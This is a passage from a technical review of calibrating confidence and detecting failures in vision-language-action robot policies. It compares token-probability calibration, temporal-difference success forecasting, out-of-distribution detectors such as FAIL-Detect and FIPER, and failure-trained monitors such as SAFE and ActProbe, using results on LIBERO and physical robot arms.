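A prompt and accurate reply does not help if the question does not address what the robot is unsure about. Liang and colleagues describe a robot that is told to bring a soda and offers Coke, Sprite and an apple. This counts as a successful request for help, although the apple does not fit the request. In their test, 51.0% of KnowNo's option sets included something that did not fit the request, compared with 27.5% for the conformal version of introspective planning and 5.5% for the direct version. Some of these questions only look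 foolish, but others can be dangerous, because a person who sees the metal bowl among the options may assume that the robot has checked that it is safe.

Poor confidence estimates also make robots waste questions. In a simulated test, Zhang, Hu and colleagues limited how many objects a robot could ask about and compared ways of choosing them. Choosing by the vision-language model's stated confidence was barely better than choosing at random, especially for finding all the targets. Adding conformal prediction helped little, because the candidate list still came from the same poor scores.

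These experiments show more about how the robot behaves than about how the person does. Ren and colleagues assumed faithful answers and simulated the food preferences, with a strong preference for eggs and fruit over doughnuts. In the Fetch trials, a human evaluator confirmed the objects, and the researchers assumed the evaluator was reliable. The reported success rates therefore apply to attentive helpers who understand the question. An engineer would need to measure h and w with the intended users before relying on them in a home.

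## Confidence in an action and the chance that the task succeeds

A robot that has understood a request may still fail to carry it out. Anyone deciding whether to let it continue needs the probability that the episode will succeed, given what has happened so far:

P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

A token-based VLA outputs the probability of its next command, P(aₜ | hₜ), not the probability that the task succeeds, P(Y = 1 | hₜ). Here hₜ is the history of observations and actions up to step t, and Y = 1 means success. Because the model learned from demonstrations, P(aₜ | hₜ) estimates how likely a demonstrator would be to give the same command.

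Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use a two-step example to show that a policy's confidence in an action can differ from the chance that the task succeeds, even when the policy copies its demonstrator perfectly. At step one, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. At step two, neither action earns anything. The demonstrator always takes the rewarding action at step one and picks at random at step two, and the policy does the same. An episode succeeds if its total reward reaches 1, so every episode succeeds, yet the policy gives its last action a probability of only 0.5. That probability is perfectly calibrated as a prediction of the demonstrator's choice, but as a forecast of success it has a Brier score of 0.25, no better than an uninformed 50% forecast.

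The reverse error is more dangerous. Suppose a robot drops and breaks a mug on the way to a shelf. Demonstrators nearly always moved towards the shelf at this stage, so the policy may give continuing towards the shelf a probability of 0.97, although the chance of success is now zero. Zollo and Zemel note that a policy can remain confident in its next action after an irreversible failure, even when that action is an attempt to recover.

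A robot can often correct a slightly wrong command at the next step, and some commands make no difference to the result, so multiplying the command probabilities does not give the chance that the task succeeds.

A policy's confidence in an action may still be related to the chance that the task succeeds. Zollo and Zemel argue that a policy tends to assign high probabilities in familiar situations, where it is also more likely to succeed. Low probabilities can indicate an ambiguous scene or one unlike the training data. The strength of this relation has to be measured.

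### Token probabilities as forecasts of success

Zollo and Zemel tested four openly available token-based VLAs (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm performs household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They used four suites of ten tasks, with 50 starting arrangements per task. They also tested lower-precision versions of OpenVLA on three suites, for a total of 22 combinations of model and suite with 500 episodes each.

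Before the robot moved, they computed the confidence as the average probability of the chosen tokens. The table shows six of the combinations. Its last column gives s(1 − s), the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the success rate s.

| Policy and suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
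| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct were better calibrated on suites where they succeeded more often. On LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks, OpenVLA succeeded barely half the time, but its average confidence was about 0.91, assuming it was overconfident at every confidence level. Most of UniVLA's ECE on the Spatial suite came from underconfidence. The model failed in only 2.8% of episodes, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.028 of its ECE of 0.162.

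Zollo and Zemel suggest that the design of the tokens may explain the difference. In OpenVLA and MolmoAct, training directly supervises tokens for individual action dimensions, while UniVLA and NORA use compressed codes that correspond less directly to movement. No single way of combining the token probabilities suited every model. UniVLA's average ECE over the four suites fell from 0.123 to 0.049 when the researchers used the highest token probability instead of the mean, while MolmoAct's fell from 0.116 to 0.083 when they used the lowest.

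The constant forecast had a lower Brier score than the token confidence in all 22 combinations. The comparison somewhat favours the constant forecast, because it uses the success rate of the same episodes. But Zollo and Zemel found something similar when they replaced every confidence with the average for its model and suite: the Brier score generally changed only slightly. The token probabilities before the robot moves therefore seem to contain little information about which episodes will fail, so an engineer who already knows the success rate on a set of tasks would gain little from them.

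### Confidence during the episode

A policy receives more evidence as it works, so its confidence might become more useful. Zollo and Zemel measured calibration at 100 points in each episode for OpenVLA, its 8-bit version and UniVLA. For the OpenVLA models, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through, then levelled off or got worse. UniVLA's calibration also improved before getting worse. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed episodes was usually widest near the middle. Towards the end of some episodes, the policy still had high confidence in its next command although the robot had already failed beyond recovery.

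Averaging all the confidence values since the start lowered the Brier score but generally raised the ECE. The average separated successes from failures better but also squeezed the values into a narrow range. Near the end, even the group of episodes with the lowest average had high confidence, although almost none of them succeeded. Rescaling could correct much of this, as with predictor B in the opening section.

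A robot cannot wait for the halfway point of an episode, because that point is known only after the episode ends. The halfway point also tends to come later in failed episodes, because LIBERO stops an episode as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing one run to a time limit, which is 520 steps on LIBERO-10. It might be step 120 in a successful episode and step 260 in a failed one, so some of the difference in confidence could come from elapsed time.

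Zollo and Zemel illustrate how confidence could be used to decide when to stop a robot that is putting a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule would stop the robot only if its confidence was in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and its gripper was touching an object or within a few inches of one. In one episode, the rule could have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over. In another, confidence began below the threshold, but the rule would have let the robot continue because it was not yet near anything, and the robot went on to succeed. The rule would also have interrupted a successful grasp. They judged distance by eye and present the rule as a proof of concept.

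### Rephrasing the instruction

Two instructions with the same meaning can produce different confidence values. Zollo and Zemel used a language model to write 20 versions of each instruction, such as "lift" or "grasp" for "pick up". They ran the policy on every version and averaged the results:

c_ens = (1/20) Σ cᵢ, summed over the 20 versions

The robot still acts on the original instruction, so this prompt ensemble changes the reported confidence but not the action. It requires 20 extra runs of the policy, although a computer can process them together.

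| Policy and suite | ECE, original instruction | ECE, prompt ensemble | Brier score, original | Brier score, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

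The ensemble cut OpenVLA's ECE by about 40% on two suites and 24% on the third, but made little difference to the other models. The Brier scores hardly changed, so the ensemble mainly corrected the level of confidence and did little to identify which episodes would fail. Unfamiliar wording may lower confidence, which would help an overconfident model such as OpenVLA but not an underconfident one such as UniVLA.

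The ensemble also averages confidence in up to 20 different movements, most of which the robot never makes, so the average is no longer the probability of a single command. When Zollo and Zemel compared OpenVLA's first actions, the complete arm movement was the same as under the original instruction for only 13% of rephrasings on Spatial, 43% on Object and 10% on Goal, though the differences were mostly small and the gripper command agreed more than 99% of the time. Finding out how the average relates to success requires comparing it with outcomes.

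### Rescaling each action dimension

Ordinary Platt scaling, described in the opening section, fits one curve to the overall confidence. Zollo and Zemel found that this hides differences between action dimensions. When they treated each dimension's token probability as a forecast of success, the ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions, and no dimension was consistently the best or worst. Their action-wise Platt scaling fits a separate curve for each:

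c̃ = (1/D) Σ σ(α_d p_d + β_d)

Here D is the number of action dimensions, and p_d is the probability of the chosen token for dimension d. The constant α_d sets how strongly the estimate responds to p_d, and β_d shifts the estimate up or down. A policy with seven action dimensions needs 14 constants instead of two. The researchers fitted them on 100 episodes and tested them on the other 400, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. The separate curves consistently gave a lower ECE than a single curve, by almost 20% in some cases.

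The rescaled value for the wrist estimates the chance that the whole episode will succeed, based only on the wrist's token. It is not the probability that the wrist's rotation is correct. Even if each of the seven estimates were well calibrated, their average might not be.

Action-wise scaling also requires a separate token for each dimension, so it does not apply directly to UniVLA or NORA. All of Zollo and Zemel's results come from simulation, with policies fine-tuned on the suites used in the tests. They estimate that an equivalent physical study would take thousands of robot runs.

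### From the Brier score to a value function

Platt scaling adjusts a confidence that the policy already produces. Another approach is to train a separate network f to forecast success from the history so far. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues evaluate such a network with the sequential Brier score mentioned in the opening section:

BS(f, t) = E[(f(hₜ) − Y)²]

For a given history, the score splits into two parts:

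E[(f − Y)² | hₜ] = Var(Y | hₜ) + (f − P(Y = 1 | hₜ))²

The network cannot change the variance, which reflects how uncertain the outcome still is at that point. The other term is zero when f equals P(Y = 1 | hₜ), so the forecast with the lowest score is the true probability of success given the history.

In reinforcement learning, where machines learn from rewards, a policy's value function gives the expected total reward from a given point onwards. If success earns 1 at the end and nothing else earns anything, the expected reward is 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure), which is the probability of success. Engineers can therefore use methods for estimating value to calibrate the policy's confidence.

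The most common of these methods use the fact that a correct forecast must equal the average of the forecasts that may follow it:

V(hₜ) = E[V(hₜ₊₁) | hₜ]

Suppose a robot is about to grasp a mug, and the grasp will hold with probability 0.75. The task will succeed with probability 0.9 if the grasp holds and 0.1 if it slips. The forecast of success before the grasp should then be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. A forecast of 0.9 would be too high, because on average it would fall after the grasp.

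Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns this relation into a training loss. For an episode with T steps and outcome y, the loss is

Σ (f(hₜ) − f⁻(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)², with the sum running from t = 1 to T − 1

Training moves each forecast towards the next one and the last forecast towards the actual result. Here f⁻ is an older copy of the network, updated only occasionally to keep the targets steady.

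The alternative, Monte Carlo training, compares every forecast directly with the final result. Suppose ten recorded episodes all reach a point where the robot holds the mug by its handle. The two that began with the mug near the edge of the table failed. Of the eight that began with it in the middle, six succeeded. Monte Carlo training estimates the chance of success from the edge as 0/2. TD training estimates the chance of success once the robot holds the mug as 6/10, and uses that estimate for both starting positions.

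The TD estimate of 0.6 draws on ten episodes instead of two, so it varies less by chance. But it is right only if the network's input contains everything that affects whether the task succeeds. If lifting a mug from the edge leaves it hanging loosely in the gripper, and the input does not show this, the low Monte Carlo estimate may be more accurate.

### Tests of temporal-difference calibration

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested their method, TDQC, on recordings of four VLAs attempting LIBERO-10 and of two physical arms, a WidowX and a Franka, picking up and placing objects. In each of 21 random splits, they trained the forecasting network on some tasks and held out two or three for testing.

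The main comparison was with SAFE-RNN, a version of a failure detector that takes the VLA's internal activations as input. It uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. SAFE-RNN uses Monte Carlo training, while the new version uses the TD loss with the same type of network and input. The table gives averages on tasks that were not in the training data. The constant-forecast baseline is again s(1 − s), where s is each policy's overall success rate.

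| Policy and setting | Brier, SAFE-RNN | Brier, TD loss | Brier, constant forecast | AUROC, SAFE-RNN | AUROC, TD loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.248 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.085 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.240 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π₀-FAST, Franka | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.250 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
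| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.146 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The TD loss lowered the Brier score in five of the six settings. For π₀, it also greatly improved the ranking of failures above successes, though SAFE-RNN's AUROC there varied widely between divisions (standard deviation 0.21). For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and for UniVLA, the ranking worsened slightly although the Brier score improved.

The UniVLA result looks best against the simplest baseline, average token probability, but that baseline's Brier score of 0.53 is weak evidence of how well the token probabilities were calibrated. (This UniVLA is a different model from the one that Zollo and Zemel tested.) Despite its name, the baseline is the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.5 gets a score of 0.69, which the evaluation treats as a 69% chance of failure.

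UniVLA also succeeded in 90.6% of episodes. A forecast of 0.906 for every episode would score about 0.085, which is better than the trained network's 0.100 on unseen tasks but worse than its 0.064 on new episodes of the tasks it had trained on. The network's forecasts were therefore useful for the tasks it had trained on, but the advantage did not carry over to new ones.

Two details of the training make the comparison harder to interpret. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tuned the TD networks for the best Brier score but the SAFE networks for the best AUROC. Each method therefore had an advantage on one measure, which may explain part of the mixed result. The researchers also report giving the rarer outcome more weight in the training loss. With nine successes for every failure, giving both outcomes equal total weight pulls an uncertain forecast towards 50% and away from the true rate of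 90%. This can improve failure detection but harms calibration.

The benefit of the TD loss also depended on the network. With a simpler network that reads each step's activations separately, it gave a lower AUROC on unseen tasks than Monte Carlo training in all six settings. With a recurrent network that received only token probabilities, it gave a higher AUROC in all five settings where those probabilities exist. For UniVLA, the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.70.

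That version is useful because it does not need access to the VLA's internal activations. On unseen tasks, its Brier score was 0.197 for OpenVLA in LIBERO-10 and 0.107 for UniVLA, close to or better than those of networks that use the activations. Token probabilities can therefore help predict success if a network learns from recorded outcomes which patterns matter and when.

### What the forecasts can be used for

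A forecast of success can help choose actions as well as monitor them. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues had OpenVLA propose ten actions at a time, simulated one step after each, and carried out the action with the highest forecast chance of success. On three unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, the average success rate reached 55% with the TD network and 50% with a network trained with the Monte Carlo method. Searching only when the forecast was low cut the extra computation by almost half and slightly reduced the success rate.

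The method needs a simulator, or a world model accurate enough to replace one. The higher success rate shows that the forecasts were useful for comparing actions. But choosing actions this way changes the policy, so the forecasts would need recalibration before anyone could treat them as the new policy's chance of success.

Forecasts also transfer poorly between robots. A network trained on OpenVLA's token probabilities in LIBERO had an AUROC of 0.54 on the physical WidowX arm, barely better than guessing. Its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 0.5. A network trained on WidowX recordings had an AUROC of 0.73 and a Brier score of 0.192.

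Even on the same robot, the share of failures in the recordings affects the forecasts. The Franka recordings contain 30 successes and 30 failures for every task, so a network trained on them learns a failure rate of 50%. If the robot succeeds in 90% of attempts in normal use, the network's forecasts of success will be far too low until engineers recalibrate them. The policies in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so any newer policy would need its own recordings.

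### Uncertainty at critical moments

A brief spell of uncertainty while the gripper closes may matter more than a long one while the arm crosses an empty table. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, call the loss of such signals in an average the "averaging trap". They computed the entropy of OpenVLA's token distribution for each of seven action dimensions and changed how the values combine into one score for the episode:

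1. They average the entropy over short windows of time and keep the highest window average.
2. They give each value a weight of α if the commanded movement in that dimension has just reversed direction, and 1 − α otherwise. A high α emphasises moments when the arm shakes or hesitates.
3. They give each dimension its own weight. A search program chooses these weights, the window length and α to maximise AUROC on half of the episodes.

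The table shows AUROC on the other half. The last column uses settings tuned only on the Spatial suite.

| Suite | Average over the episode | Highest window | All three changes | Settings from Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.936 | n/a |
| Object | 0.542 | 0.765 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| Goal | 0.641 | 0.837 | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.468 | 0.699 | 0.838 | 0.715 |

Using the highest window produced most of the improvement on three of the four suites. The search gave the gripper the maximum permitted weight on all four. This is compatible with gripper uncertainty being irrelevant while the gripper is empty and moving, because opening or closing it at the wrong moment can ruin a grasp. A fixed weight applies equally in both situations, but a network that takes the history as input might distinguish them.

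The evidence for emphasising shaky movement is weaker. On the Object and Goal suites, the search set α to 0.05, which gives steady movement 19 times the weight of a reversal. Yet the settings from Spatial, with α at 0.95, worked about as well there, so the direction of the weighting apparently mattered little.

Episode length may also inflate the results. Failed LIBERO episodes usually run longer, so they contain more windows and more chances for a high score. If the scores were pure noise and failed episodes had twice as many independent windows as successful ones, a failed episode would have a higher maximum score than a successful one two times out of three, giving an AUROC of 0.67. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting all episodes of a task to the length of the shortest. Tang and colleagues score whole episodes and describe no such correction.

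Length is probably not the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues also tried using the single most uncertain moment, which should favour longer episodes too, and it did worse than the plain average. Because the score covers whole episodes, a window with high uncertainty may come after the robot has already failed. The AUROC of 0.838 therefore does not measure how often the score would have warned in time. The score is also not a probability of failure, since the search optimized only the ranking.

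### Predicting when a robot needs help

A supervisor may care more about whether the robot needs help now than about the final result. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network to predict, before each action chunk, whether π₀-FAST needs help. The network's inputs are each token's entropy, negative log-probability, and estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

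The last two come from the model's raw scores, because softmax discards their overall size. If a model's top K tokens have scores α₁ to α_K, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is

K / Σ(αₖ + 1)

Two tokens that each score 10 have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the same as two that each score 1. But the epistemic estimate is 0.09 when the scores are 10 and 0.5 when they are 1, as if higher scores reflected more evidence. They may not, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training does not directly teach a model to give familiar cases high scores.

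Karli and colleagues compared two kinds of training label. For strong labels, an expert marked every step at which the proposed action would not advance the task. For weak labels, they recorded only whether the episode succeeded, assuming that a successful robot never needed help and a failed one needed it at least once. During training with weak labels, a formula close to a maximum combines the step scores into one score for the episode:

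episode score = (1/λ) log Σ exp(λ × step score), with λ = 6

Weak labels take much less effort to collect, but they train the network to ignore fumbles that the robot recovered from. The table compares both versions with a conformal threshold on entropy.

| Method | Steps flagged in successful episodes | Steps flagged in failed episodes | Average step of first request in failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
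| Entropy threshold | 3.1% | 11.8% | 6.9 |
| Strong labels | 4.7% | 47.2% | 5.6 |
| Weak labels | 0.8% | 10.5% | 7.9 |

The network with strong labels triggered help requests earliest and most persistently in failed episodes, but it also averaged 0.71 requests per successful episode, compared with 0.12 for weak labels. If the robot succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes, strong labels would lead to about 64 requests in the successes and 71 in the failures. Nearly half of the interruptions would come in episodes that would have succeeded anyway, though some of them might still have saved time. Weak labels would lead to about 27 requests, 11 of them in successful episodes.

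Karli and colleagues acknowledge that the strong labels are subjective, because annotators can disagree about what counts as progress. The network's output is therefore closest to the probability that the annotator would call for help at a given step. This output can be low just before an unforeseeable accident and high during a clumsy attempt that eventually works.

Success or failure also doesn't measure how well the robot performed the task. By LIBERO's standard, a robot that scrapes a mug along the wall while delivering it still succeeds. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Visual Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle et al., 2025), which Zollo and Zemel cite, compares measures of uncertainty and of execution quality with human ratings of how well robots carried out manipulation tasks. An uncertainty score that correlates strongly with such ratings could help find careless movements,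 but it would still not be a probability of success.

Agents that plan in text can also state their confidence, as language models do. *Uncertainty in Action* (2025) tested this with agents in the video game Minecraft and found that prompting them to reason step by step improved calibration. The wording of the prompt determines which event the stated confidence refers to. An agent sent to collect wood could reasonably be 95% sure that it sees a tree, 80% sure that walking forward is the right next move and 40% sure that it will return with the wood before nightfall.

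## Telling unfamiliar situations from failing ones

A forecast of success learned from past episodes may be worthless in a scene unlike any of them. Many monitors therefore detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the policy's training data, on the assumption that the policy will fail on them.

For a monitor built on this argument to work, unfamiliar inputs must usually lead to failure, or it will raise false alarms. Failures must also usually come with unfamiliar inputs, or it will miss them. Suppose someone leaves fruit in the background while a robot puts a bowl on a plate. The camera images are new, but the fruit is not in the way and the robot succeeds. The robot can also fail when the scene is exactly as it was in training, for example if the bowl slips out of the gripper.

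Römer, Seeliger and colleagues recorded both successes in unfamiliar scenes and failures in familiar ones. They added fruit, a pan and other new objects to the background while a physical robot arm carried out three tabletop tasks. The robot still succeeded in 85 of 152 attempts, so raising an alarm on every attempt would have been wrong 56% of the time. They also tested policies on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The policies failed 80% of the time, even though the test episodes came from the same distribution as the training data.

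Unfamiliarity does make failure more likely, but how much more depends on what has changed. The table shows how often SmolVLA, a small VLA, completed ten long tasks in LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO simulator that alters the scene in various ways.

| What changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% |
| Layout of the objects | 64% |
| Lighting | 60% |
| Background | 55% |
| Robot's starting pose | 39% |
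| Sensor noise | 37% |
| Camera position | 34% |
| Wording of the instruction | 6% |

The size of a change in the input is clearly a poor predictor of its effect on the policy. A change of lighting alters nearly every pixel and lowers performance by 19 percentage points, but a reworded instruction makes the policy almost useless without changing the images at all. The changes also differ in severity, so the ranking of their effects is only rough.

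An OOD detector can pick up a slipped grasp because demonstrations usually show only successes, which makes a closed, empty gripper above a plate unfamiliar. But the detector has to respond to this small difference and ignore the fruit, which may take up more of the image.

### Scores computed from observations

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, introduced FAIL-Detect, a framework that learns only from successful episodes. Its most consistent score, logpZO, runs flow matching in reverse. A policy uses flow matching to turn noise into actions, while logpZO uses it to turn an observation O, made up of image features and joint readings, into a noise vector Z. The score is the squared length of that vector:

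score = |Z|²

If O resembles the training data, Z should look like a draw from a standard Gaussian, whose density is proportional to exp(−|Z|²/2), so a longer Z is less likely. With 100 features, the score |Z|² would average about 100 for familiar observations, with a standard deviation of 14, so a score of 200 would be extreme. Computing the density of O would also require tracking how the flow stretches and compresses space, which is difficult with many features.

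Random network distillation (RND) measures unfamiliarity with two networks. Engineers freeze the first, g, at its random starting values and train the second, f, to reproduce its outputs on successful episodes. The score is the gap between them:

score = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖²

The outputs of g are arbitrary, so f can match them only on inputs similar to its training data. In FAIL-Detect, the input x contains the observation and the planned actions.

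Xu and colleagues tested these and seven other scores on four simulated tasks, with and without a bump that raised the camera by 10 cm during the episode. They also used a physical two-armed robot, which folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. A detector that flags every episode or none scores 50%.

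Choosing the best score for each setting after seeing the results gives an average of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. No single score did that well across all settings. The most consistent score, logpZO, ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons and 9 of 12 physical ones.

A score based on unfamiliarity can catch a slip, as when logpZO crossed its threshold in one simulated episode as a square part slipped from the gripper. Harmless changes were more of a problem. Xu and colleagues set thresholds using successful episodes in familiar conditions, then crumpled the towel beforehand or swapped it for a green one. On the physical robot, some detectors then flagged most attempts, including successful ones. Setting the thresholds using successes from the new conditions helped, but engineers cannot do that for changes they have not foreseen.

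Xu and colleagues point out that some of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and arguably deserved an alarm. They also note that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Such a score could detect a dropped part while depending little on the rest of the scene.

### Scores computed from planned actions

If the fruit doesn't change the policy's actions, a detector based on those actions can also be unaffected by it. Most policies plan a chunk of commands but carry out only the first part before planning again. In Push-T, for example, a policy might plan 16 commands and carry out 8. The last 8 commands of the old plan and the first 8 of the new one then cover the same time steps.

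Sentinel, a monitor that Christopher Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares these overlapping plans. To compute its score, STAC, it samples many chunks at each step (256 in one set-up) and measures the statistical distance between the old and new samples where they overlap. Sentinel adds up these distances over the episode and sounds an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set on successful episodes. It also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. Later comparisons mostly leave out this check.

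A large distance between successive sets of sampled plans can indicate that the policy keeps changing course, but it can also result from an ordinary choice. Suppose a policy could pass an obstacle on either side, and half of its sampled plans go each way. Once the robot has moved slightly left, all the new plans go left, so the distance between the two sets is large even though nothing is wrong.

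Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use entropy to avoid this problem. Their action-chunk entropy (ACE) samples a batch of chunks, sorts the predicted gripper positions into bins for each future step, and adds up the entropies:

ACE = Σ H(sampled positions at step i), summed over the steps of the chunk

Suppose a policy samples ten positions, five of them 10 cm to the left and five 10 cm to the right. Their standard deviation is 10 cm, but they fill only two bins when the bins are 2 cm wide, so their entropy is 1 bit. If a second policy's ten positions were spread evenly between −9 and 9 cm, their standard deviation would be only 5.7 cm, but their entropy would be 3.3 bits. Judged by standard deviation, the first policy seems less certain, even though it has two clear plans and the second has none.

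The FIPER monitor combines ACE with a version of RND that uses the output of the policy's own image encoder. It sums each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums are high. Fruit in the background should raise the RND score without making the actions more uncertain. Inconsistent demonstrations can make the actions uncertain even when the RND score is low.

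Römer, Kobras and colleagues compared the detectors in three simulated environments and two physical ones, in which robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape or pushed a chair. Each environment included some altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size. The table shows averages over the five environments and gives the alarm time as a share of the maximum episode length.

| Detector | Reads | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
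|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observations | 69% | 0.35 |
| RND | Observations | 67% | 0.18 |
| STAC | Actions | 68% | 0.42 |
| ACE | Actions | 74% | 0.25 |
| FIPER | Both | 78% | 0.30 |

FIPER's balanced accuracy was 85% on the rope and 96% on the chair, compared with 65% and 92% for logpZO. Sounding the alarm only when both scores were high caught 91% of failures, with false alarms on 35% of successes. With the same type of threshold, sounding it when either score was high caught every failure, but with false alarms on 95% of successes.

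An operator would still get an alarm in about a third of successful episodes. Römer, Kobras and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results in these same environments, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

### Learning from labelled failures

Another approach is to train a detector on examples of failure. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on a VLA's internal activations, labelling each episode only by its final outcome. Versions of this detector were the baseline for temporal-difference calibration in the previous section.

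The idea came from a plot of π₀-FAST's activations on ten LIBERO tasks. Activations from failing episodes of different tasks gathered in the same region. In one episode they stayed outside the region until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it. If failing states look alike across tasks, a detector trained on some tasks could work on others. SAFE's simpler version computes a score between 0 and 1 from the activations e at each step and adds up the results:

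score at step t = Σ σ(g(e_k)), summed over steps k = 1 to t

Training raises this sum in failed episodes and lowers it in successful ones. On tasks held out from training, SAFE's AUROC averaged 0.780 over four combinations of policy and simulator. The best baseline, which measures whether the current activations lie closer to stored successes or stored failures, averaged 0.739, and logpZO averaged 0.710. Gu and colleagues gave these baselines the failed episodes too, so SAFE's lead does not come from extra labels. But in two of the four combinations, methods that compare sampled actions did better than SAFE.

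The running sum can only rise, so longer episodes tend to end with higher scores. Failed LIBERO episodes usually run longer, as the previous section explained, so part of the AUROC may reflect episode length.

Failures are hard to collect on a physical robot. For the physical test, Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, 780 episodes in total. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time, collecting 30 failures takes about 150 attempts per task, and some of them may damage the robot or its surroundings. Failures are easier to collect in simulation, but Gu and colleagues say it is unclear how well a detector trained on simulated failures would transfer to a physical robot.

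Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, also train on labelled failures, but their detector reads only the policy's planned actions. This makes it usable with a policy whose internal activations are inaccessible. It computes two numbers from each new chunk:

consistency error = mean squared difference between the old and new plans where they overlap

magnitude = √(sum of the squares of all commands in the chunk)

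The consistency error serves the same purpose as STAC but needs only one sampled chunk per step. It is high when the policy keeps revising its plan. A large magnitude can indicate an oversized correction, which often precedes a failure. A small recurrent network estimates the probability of failure from the consistency error, the magnitude, the elapsed time and a description of the task.

Huang and colleagues compared ActProbe with other detectors on the first quarter of each episode. The table shows AUROC on tasks not in the training data. SAFE here is the version with the running sum, and STAC is a version that needs only one sample.

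| Policy and simulator | ActProbe | SAFE | logpZO | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.714 | 0.589 | 0.583 | 0.652 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.738 | 0.679 | 0.526 | n/a |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.763 | 0.615 | 0.655 | 0.738 |
| π₀.₅, RoboCasa | 0.738 | 0.710 | 0.672 | 0.660 |

The results were closer on tasks from the training data, where SAFE did better with OpenVLA and π₀.₅. Huang and colleagues suggest that internal activations mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a small network trained on them learns details of its training tasks. Planned actions contain less of that detail.

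The measure may slightly favour ActProbe, because its network receives the elapsed time and the first quarter of a failed attempt usually lasts longer than that of a successful one.

The physical test was much less encouraging. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on simulated episodes with one robot, then tested it on a different, humanoid robot that had to pick up a pear or a milk carton. A method was right if it sounded an alarm in a failed trial or stayed silent in a successful one. ActProbe was right in 6 of 12 trials with the pear and 5 of 12 with the milk carton. SAFE was right in 2 and 3, and STAC in 0 and 1. On each task, at least one of two fixed strategies, always sounding the alarm or never sounding it, would have been right in 6 or more trials. STAC was wrong in 23 of its 24 trials, which suggests that the alarm thresholds did not carry over to the new robot.

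### Velocity-field disagreement

Epistemic uncertainty can help distinguish harmless novelty from likely failure without labelled failures. If fruit appears in the background and several versions of the policy would still make the same movement, the fruit probably does not matter. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues used this idea to build a score for flow-matching policies, which have no token probabilities. They fine-tuned one pretrained policy twice on the same data in different random orders, then measured how much the two copies disagreed.

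Their derivation starts from mutual information, the opening section's measure of epistemic uncertainty. For M versions of the model with action distributions p₁ to p_M and average p̄, it can also take this form:

I ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over actions drawn from p, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The average p̄ is awkward to compute for a flow-matching policy. But the divergence from an average is never more than the average of the divergences, so

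I ≤ (1/M²) Σᵢⱼ D(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ), summed over all pairs.

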